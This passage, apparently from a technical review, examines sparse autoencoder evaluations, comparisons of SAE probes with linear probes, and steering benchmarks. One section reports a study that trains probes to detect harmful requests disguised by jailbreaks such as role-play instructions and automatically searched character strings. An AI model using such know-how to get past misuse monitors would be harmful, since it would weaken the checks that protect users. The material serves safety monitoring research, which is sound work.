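Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so a dictionary can't be checked against them directly. Korznikov and colleagues instead created artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. Their dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as dimensions, which is closer to practice than the ratio of about two in many earlier synthetic tests.

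When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining 67% of the variance.

In the test with unequal frequencies, the SAEs found almost only the most common features, which helps explain the gap between explained variance and recovery. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that represents only those can explain more than half of the variance. This explanation does not work when all features are equally common, so the latents in that test must mostly be other directions that happen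 to reconstruct the activations fairly well.

The test is also harsh because 20 features in 100 dimensions are about three times as crowded as 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so they interfere with one another more. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. These include BatchTopK, which differs from TopK only in selecting latents across a batch instead of token by token.

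The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in real text. On a second synthetic dataset with correlated features, TopK again matched the true directions best. At an L0 of 100, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. All three explained at least 84% of the variance, so high explained variance does not show that an autoencoder has recovered the true features.

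### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a control that is the reverse of a random transformer. They kept the trained language model and prevented part of the SAE from learning. They tried three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
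- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when latents activate stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the widely quoted result, these baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores for interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results) and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

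| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the fully trained SAE in every column. Across three sites in two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference does not show that two SAEs are equally good.

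The editing results from the other two sites are hard to use because none of the SAEs there scored much better than an edit that did nothing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

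Two of the three famous figures depend on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much this baseline can learn. Let u be a latent's starting direction and v any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The latent may move to

d = 0.8u + 0.6v

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u, exactly the limit. Its similarity with v is 0.6, and v can be any direction perpendicular to u that is useful to learn.

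In 2,304 dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is very large. A random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with v, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to match a feature far more closely than a random direction would.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline can't learn real features, because the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument that no latent can match the feature with a similarity of 1, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to edit a fact.

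The paper's own results for tighter limits support this objection. In the table below, the frozen and soft-frozen decoders all start from uniformly random directions. The earlier table uses a better version of the frozen decoder, whose random directions follow the overall spread of the real activations.

| Lowest similarity allowed with the start | Highest possible similarity with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Causal editing |
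|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Editing improves quickly once the directions can move, so a little learning seems to achieve most of what full training does. That is different from random directions doing equally well. Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same pattern as "lazy training", in which an SAE reduces its error by slightly adjusting its random starting directions. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one SAE were still close to where they began, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. If that interpretation is right, an SAE can score well before its latents have settled on particular features, which is also a problem with the scores.

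The objection does not apply to the fully frozen baselines, because their frozen directions cannot move. They did clearly worse than the fully trained SAE on explained variance and on causal editing at layer 12. On interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen decoder came close only on sparse probing, where its score of 0.69 was not significantly below the trained SAE's 0.72.

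This last result is the strongest evidence against the scores. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to choose the best latent from tens of thousands, and some latents in a collection that large will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The gap was a little wider with five latents, at 0.80 against 0.85. However, the baseline is only partly random, because its encoder can still learn when each latent should activate.

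### An audit of the benchmarks

In May 2026, Chanin tested the scores with an SAE that had no learned parts, only random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as a published Gemma Scope SAE. A second control kept the published SAE's encoder but shuffled its decoder, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction.

| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
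|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Entirely random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

All three scores separate the published SAE from the random one. But the random SAE still gets 0.74 on sparse probing, which could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result without this baseline. Shuffling the decoder doesn't lower the sparse probing or interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents activate. This also explains why freezing the decoder lowers them only slightly. A good result on either score is therefore no evidence that a latent's decoder direction matches its label. Causal editing uses the decoder, and its score collapses when the decoder is wrong.

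Chanin also measured how much an SAE's score changes between evaluations with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so one run each could not have reliably separated 0.69 from 0.72. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing. TPP was much noisier. With ten latents switched off, the standard deviation between runs was 39% of the average score.

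TPP and SCR can also fall while an SAE is learning, as described earlier, and this happens even in tests that switch off fewer than 500 latents. Chanin tracked four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, and TPP fell for all four whenever the test switched off 50 or more latents. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of ten latents. TPP and SCR were among the five scores on which Matryoshka SAEs did best in SAEBench.

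To test whether the scores reflect how well SAEs recover true features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, some of them general features with more specific ones beneath them. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality as the average similarity between its decoder directions and the known features, then calculated the rank correlation between each score and true quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the SAEs in the same order.

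- For sparse probing, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn.
- For TPP, it was about zero at the usual setting.
- For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so at the larger setting better SAEs tended to score worse.

Even with ten latents, a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the known features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing can detect a bad SAE but has trouble ranking good ones. With 16 latents and single-feature tasks, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This test could not cover interpretability or causal editing, which need real text or a real language model.

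The most reliable score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. Its results varied by about 0.2% between repeated runs. It separated SAEs of different designs throughout training but was much less able to separate the four Matryoshka variants. Rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for SAEs of different designs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants, so the choice of score largely determined which Matryoshka variant seemed best.

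### What a good score can certify

How to interpret a score depends on which controls score lower. A high interpretability score shows that a language model can describe when many latents activate. Latents from random transformers can score about as well, so the score does not show that the model being studied learned those patterns in training. A high sparse probing score shows that a few latents carry information about the tested concepts, but sparse probing does not test the decoder. Causal editing provides better evidence that latents affect the model as intended, at least where a trained SAE scores well above 0.5, but SAEBench tests it only on facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

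High explained variance certifies only that the dictionary reconstructs activations well, although it varies less between runs than the other scores.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several seeds, and report the gap between the full SAE and the baselines for each score separately. A large gap would be good evidence that the full SAE has learned something the frozen baselines could not. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

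An average score is also weak evidence about any particular latent. Karvonen and colleagues note that scores based on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of a dictionary, because few concepts have reliable labels. A researcher who wants to rely on one latent needs to test it directly, as Bricken and colleagues did for an Arabic script latent.

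## Detecting known concepts: autoencoder features against linear probes

SAEBench compares dictionaries with one another, but someone who wants to detect spam or dangerous requests needs to know whether a classifier built from latents works better than one built without them. The natural baseline is a linear probe, which takes little compute to train. Both methods can use the same activations and labelled examples, so they can be compared directly. In most published comparisons the linear probe did at least as well, and several early advantages for SAEs shrank or disappeared when researchers improved the baseline.

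### Why researchers expected latents to help

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can't add information, and it usually loses some. With plenty of clean labels, a probe on the activation should therefore do at least as well as one on the latents. Researchers hoped that latents would help when labels are few or misleading. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels explained this hope in a 2024 post about a two-week project.

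An activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of about 3,500 numbers. A probe with one weight per number can separate 30 labelled texts in many ways, most of which will fail on new text. If the SAE already has a latent for the concept, a few labels may be enough to identify it. The same argument applies to unbalanced data, where one class has few examples.

A probe with thousands of weights can learn the errors in its training labels along with the concept. An autoencoder latent for ungrammatical sentences responds to the same sentences however they are labeled, so a probe that relies on it cannot easily fit those errors.

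The last case is shifted data, where the texts to classify differ from the training texts in source, style or language. A probe on the whole activation can use any difference between the two training classes, including an accidental one such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few concepts seemed more likely to use the intended one.

### Building the two probes

Suppose a researcher has texts labelled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they do not. Let x be the activation at the last token of a text. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, estimates the probability that the label is 1 as

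p = s(w·x + b), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels probable, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights to limit overfitting. An SAE probe uses the same texts and labels:

1. Run the SAE's encoder on each activation to get the latents z.
2. For each latent, calculate its average strength on texts labelled 1 and on texts labelled 0, and take the absolute difference.
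3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on those k strengths, with an L1 penalty on its weights.

With k = 16, the last step fits 17 parameters instead of about 3,500. But the third step also uses the labels, so with few examples it can pick irrelevant latents by chance.

Researchers usually compare such probes by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

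### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expanded the project to 113 classification datasets. The tasks include recognising spam, telling whether an athlete plays basketball, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with another public collection, Llama Scope.

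The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The competing methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using the raw activation.

To test whether SAE probes were worth adding to existing methods, the researchers simulated how a practitioner would choose among them. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with only the five baselines available and once with SAE probes added. Comparing only test scores could mislead, because the best of many SAE probes will sometimes beat a baseline by luck, and a practitioner could not have known in advance which probe to use.

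With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUC fell slightly, so these probes had looked better on the validation data than they were. The difficult conditions, where the researchers had expected an advantage, gave no better result:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average effect of using SAE probes |
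|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Language, names or type of example, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are wrong or data is shifted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tested every condition except shifted data and again found no overall advantage for SAE probes.

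The design favoured the baselines in some ways and SAE probes in others. The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma throughout because the baselines did best there, although some concepts may have cleaner latents at other layers. They also looked at test scores when choosing which SAEs and values of k to use, and broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Ties were common when there were very few examples, because many methods then had a perfect validation score.

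The earlier post had reported much more promising results. Across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. At high rates of label noise, they beat logistic regression on more than 60% of datasets. But these counts ignore the size of the losses, and both the wins and the losses of SAE probes were largest when there were few training examples. The authors later added a note to the post saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

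### A latent that did not recognise French

A latent that seems perfect on one dataset can fail on a shifted version of it. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent, labelled as responding to living rooms and parlours, had an AUC of 0.999 on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64.

They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent activated more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not activate on the French one. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, activated on descriptions in several languages. In their earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels had found the same weakness in a latent for "control group" and attributed it to the mainly English text used to train Gemma's SAEs.

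The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents were causing the poor results on shifted data. For each of three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight most useful latents by how relevant their labels seemed. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of whether a passage answers a question, but did not help on the third task. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

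The labels also did not reliably indicate which latents would still work. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last of the eight, but that latent had the highest AUC on French text (0.648).

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

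### Reading every token

A probe on the last token depends on the model carrying the relevant information to that token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic instead used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text to recognise requests for dangerous information about biological weapons.

With this method, called max-pooling, latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on synthetic prompts. The clearest advantage was on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, for instance in base64. There the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The SAEs were trained partly on extra biology text, which improved their results on most test sets.

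Max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. A latent is usually zero, so its maximum is a good sign of whether its concept appears anywhere in the text. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and can be positive or negative, so the maximum of each one has no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling raw activations this way worked poorly, and they trained a better alternative, an attention-pooled probe:

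score = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_u e^(q·x_u)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector v determines what the probe detects in it. The weights a_t add up to one, so the score is a weighted average over the text.

When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes with max-pooling beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added attention-pooled baselines and chose between pooling and the last token for each method, the figure fell to 8.7%. So more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing probes that used the whole text with baselines that used only the last token.

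The researchers could not test whether an attention-pooled probe would also have matched the SAE on translated and encoded prompts, because they did not have Anthropic's dataset. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

### Finding errors in a dataset

Because latents have labels, a person can inspect the ones a classifier uses and notice a mistake in the data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. That correlation held in their synthetic training data, but such instructions are irrelevant to whether a prompt is dangerous.

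Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without using writing style. The researchers could also detect the problem without an SAE, because an ordinary logistic regression probe run over about 2.8 million tokens of general text was also most active on punctuation.

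They also studied CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often classified sentences as ungrammatical when they were labelled grammatical, and many of them were plainly ungrammatical, including "He will can go". Logistic regression found the same kind of labelling errors. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the label for 25% of them. In the original CoLA study, the combined judgements of human speakers differed from 13% of the labels. The 25% figure depends partly on the models' instructions, which included checking punctuation.

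On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent matched the language models' labels more often than logistic regression did. This supports the idea that a single latent is less likely to learn wrong labels. But the two classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the original labels were right.

In these cases, latents made a problem easier to notice but were not the only way to find it. They are still useful for their convenience, since Neuronpedia already provides labels and examples for many of them, while someone studying a linear probe has to collect examples for it.

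### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study on detecting requests for harmful help even when a user adds a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The researchers added four jailbreaks, including role-play instructions and a string of characters found by automated search. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only for the text's word count.

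The test on shifted data used requests from other sources, two jailbreaks not used to train the probes, and two new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850.

| Probe | Data like the training data | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
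| One SAE latent | Could not fit the training data well | Worse than the linear probe, but sometimes close |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe on the activation | 0.048 below the linear probe on the activation |

On the shifted data, the linear probe ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, while the probe on the reconstruction ranked about one in 20 wrongly. The two probes have the same number of weights, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain the difference. The SAE's reconstruction error included information about harmful intent that a safety tool needs, and losing it mattered mainly when the requests changed.

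One possible cause of the gap was the SAE's training data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but the text was general text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith and colleagues therefore tried both training new SAEs on conversations and continuing to train the existing ones on them. Both helped by a similar amount. With continued training, SAE probes closed about half the gap to the linear probe, but the probe on the SAE's reconstruction was still 0.039 worse than the probe on the original activation. Adding the requests used to train the probes to the SAE's own training data made no significant difference.

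Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result because they assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a sparse probe would use these instead of accidental cues. They suspected a mixture of three causes. Harmful intent may have no such simple form, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some. Or it may have latents for the accidental cues that are just as clear as those for the real concepts, so that making the probe sparse would not exclude the accidental cues.

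SAEs did help clean the training data. In an early version, only harmless requests included questions, which the team noticed because a latent for question marks separated the two classes well. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so its near-perfect score partly depends on work done with SAEs. The researchers thought they might have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

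### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. Their own experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other researchers had found negative results on probing, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and steering. The steering results included those from AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs also detected concepts poorly. Most of the SAE successes with clear comparisons involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

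They argued that it should not be so hard to find tasks where a major advance in interpretability beats simple methods. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as a promising sign that some of the faults could be fixed.

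In December 2025, the team gave a fuller account in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and now considered this a serious tactical mistake. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to become useful, so reducing it gave the team little guidance. The team had learned far more from its failed prediction that sparse probes would cope better with shifted data.

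The team now recommends choosing a task where success would be evidence of progress towards a real goal, and trying simple methods such as prompting and probes before complicated ones. For a concept chosen in advance, it recommends building a dataset. It still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for.

The team acknowledges that its new approach might miss some important results, because basic research can produce findings that no practical test would have predicted. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to keep. The probe experiments are strong evidence that SAEs were a poor choice for detecting known concepts, but weaker evidence about research that aims to understand how a model works.

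### Positive results from whole dictionaries

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They also used Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope, and their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They used the whole dictionary rather than a few chosen latents. They added up each latent's strength over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting list.

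This classifier had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) above 0.8. It usually did better than a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts. For toxic text in several languages, it scored 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, while the linear probe scored 0.80 to 0.85.

The results were less consistent across languages. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15 to 20% lower than those trained on the target language. Averaged over layers and language pairs, classifiers using 10 to 50 selected latents did better and varied less than those using the whole dictionary.

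These findings need not contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because Gallifant and colleagues let the SAE classifier use every token but gave the linear probe only the last one. If an insult appears early in a long message, summing latents across tokens captures it directly, while a last-token probe can detect it only if the model has carried the information forward to that token. An attention-pooled probe would have been a fairer comparison. The SAE classifier also used 16,000 to 131,000 latents, so its results do not show whether a few readable ones are enough.

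But pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, both studies examined pooling, and settling the question would require both to use the same model, data, selection of latents and classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found that replacing latent strengths with ones and zeros made their SAE probes worse. However, they took each latent's maximum and kept 128 latents, whereas Gallifant and colleagues summed each latent's values and kept all the latents.

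Gallifant and colleagues also tried to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer factual questions correctly. When the question came with the right supporting text, latents from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted this about as well as latents from the larger model. A small model might therefore help monitor a larger one. However, scores were above 80% with the right text and fell by about 20% when the researchers removed or altered it.

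### What readable inputs add

A linear probe can detect only a concept that someone has already labelled, whereas a researcher can browse an SAE's latents before choosing a concept. This advantage matters most for discovery, and tests that supply the concept and labels in advance cannot measure it.

Readable latents can also help people understand a classifier for a known concept. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One small tree used latents for dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen alive. Such trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but a person can follow every step. A linear probe is harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues note that it combines everything into one direction, while an SAE probe can show separate cues and how much each one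 matters.

This helps only if the labels are right. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent that had revealed the full stops in ChatGPT's text also had a misleading label, about statistics and measurements.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

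Linear probes may have a weakness too. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that superposition can cause both linear probes and SAEs to fail when familiar concepts appear in combinations absent from the training data.

The three directions from the earlier two-dimensional example show the problem. Suppose that the directions d1, d2 and d3 are 120 degrees apart and that exactly two features are present at a time, each with strength 1. A probe has to detect the first feature. Its training data contains only two combinations, the first feature with the second and the second with the third:

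- The first and second features give the activation d1 + d2, which equals −d3, and the label is 1.
- The second and third features give d2 + d3, which equals −d1, and the label is 0.

The probe that separates these two points by the widest margin has its boundary halfway between them. When the first and third features appear together for the first time, the activation is −d2. The three activations form an equilateral triangle, so the new one lies exactly on the boundary. The probe therefore can't determine whether the first feature is present, even though it classified its training data perfectly. A method that is given the three directions, and the constraint that only two features can be present with positive strengths, can still find the correct answer.

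The same difficulty could arise in much larger spaces. Suppose a model has m concepts, of which k are present at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite results that finding the concepts requires roughly k·ln(m/k) dimensions with a nonlinear method and roughly (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) with a linear one. For a million concepts with 100 present, these formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical activation has about 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. The formulas leave out unknown constants, so these figures are rough.

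In synthetic tests, the researchers used FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. When they gave it the true directions, its accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97 for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. When it had to learn the directions itself, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more concepts, it failed to learn the right directions and fell behind the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

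Replacing an SAE's encoder with this slower search did not help much, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions. This agrees with the earlier finding that a better search recovers little of the reconstruction error in real language models. More training data did not close the gap for SAEs, although it greatly helped the slower method when there were only 100 concepts.

The researchers then compared the methods on real activations, using eight text classification datasets from SAEBench. On Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe averaged 95.62% accuracy, compared with 94.63% for a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents. The slower method averaged 95.79%. It beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, but by very little. On Pythia-70M, the SAE and the linear probe tied at 92.21%, and the slower method reached 92.38%.

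These datasets do not contain new combinations of concepts, so they cannot show whether linear probes on real models have the weakness found in the synthetic tests. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations in ordinary text. Google DeepMind's test comes closest, because a harmful request with an unseen jailbreak is partly a new combination. The linear probe remained almost perfect on that test.

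## Steering a model with features

Detecting a concept requires only an SAE's encoder. Steering also uses the decoder, because the researcher changes a latent's strength and writes the result back into the model. Golden Gate Claude made steering with latents famous, but a single demonstration cannot show whether latents steer better than a prompt or a direction computed from labelled examples. In comparisons published since 2025, prompting has steered better than latents, while the difference between latents and directions computed from labelled examples has been smaller.

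### Two ways to write an edit into the model

Let z be the latents that the encoder computes for an activation x, and let z′ be the same list after an edit, such as raising one latent. One method replaces the activation with the decoded list:

x′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec

The other method adds only the change to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

If the researcher makes a null edit, so that z′ = z, adding the change returns x exactly, but replacement returns the reconstruction x̂ and discards the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment showed that this error contains information the model uses. If a replaced activation changes the output, the cause could therefore be the edited latent, the missing error or both. Lamsiyah and colleagues list null edits among the controls that can separate these causes.

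If only latent j changes, the error-preserving edit is x + (z′_j − z_j)d_j. Steering with one latent therefore adds a multiple of a single direction, as does steering with a difference-in-means direction, which is the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept. Some researchers add the same amount on every token, while others clamp the latent to a fixed value, which adds less where the latent is already active.

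When the aim is to remove a concept, keeping the reconstruction error leaves behind any part of the concept that the error contains. Even with the error kept, a large edit can produce an activation that the model never reaches on ordinary text.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with prompting, finetuning and several kinds of direction. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a corresponding latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed training were trained on 144 labelled examples per concept.

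To test detection, the researchers measured how well each method separated new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it were deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on half the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

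| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, finetuning of a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA, finetuning of a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means direction | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
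| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE latents. The difference-in-means direction also scored poorly and did only somewhat better than the latents, winning on about 59% of concepts if ties count as half a win. The result is therefore as discouraging for simple directions as it is for SAEs, although ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can steer much better when it is trained to steer.

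A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The gain in detection suggests that many automatic labels pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts.

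### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. The text that activates a latent shows what it responds to, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model write. They measured the two separately. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are also on this list.

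The output score requires one run of the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The researchers raise the latent strongly and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the unedited model. A high score means that the latent can make the model produce the tokens its direction points to.

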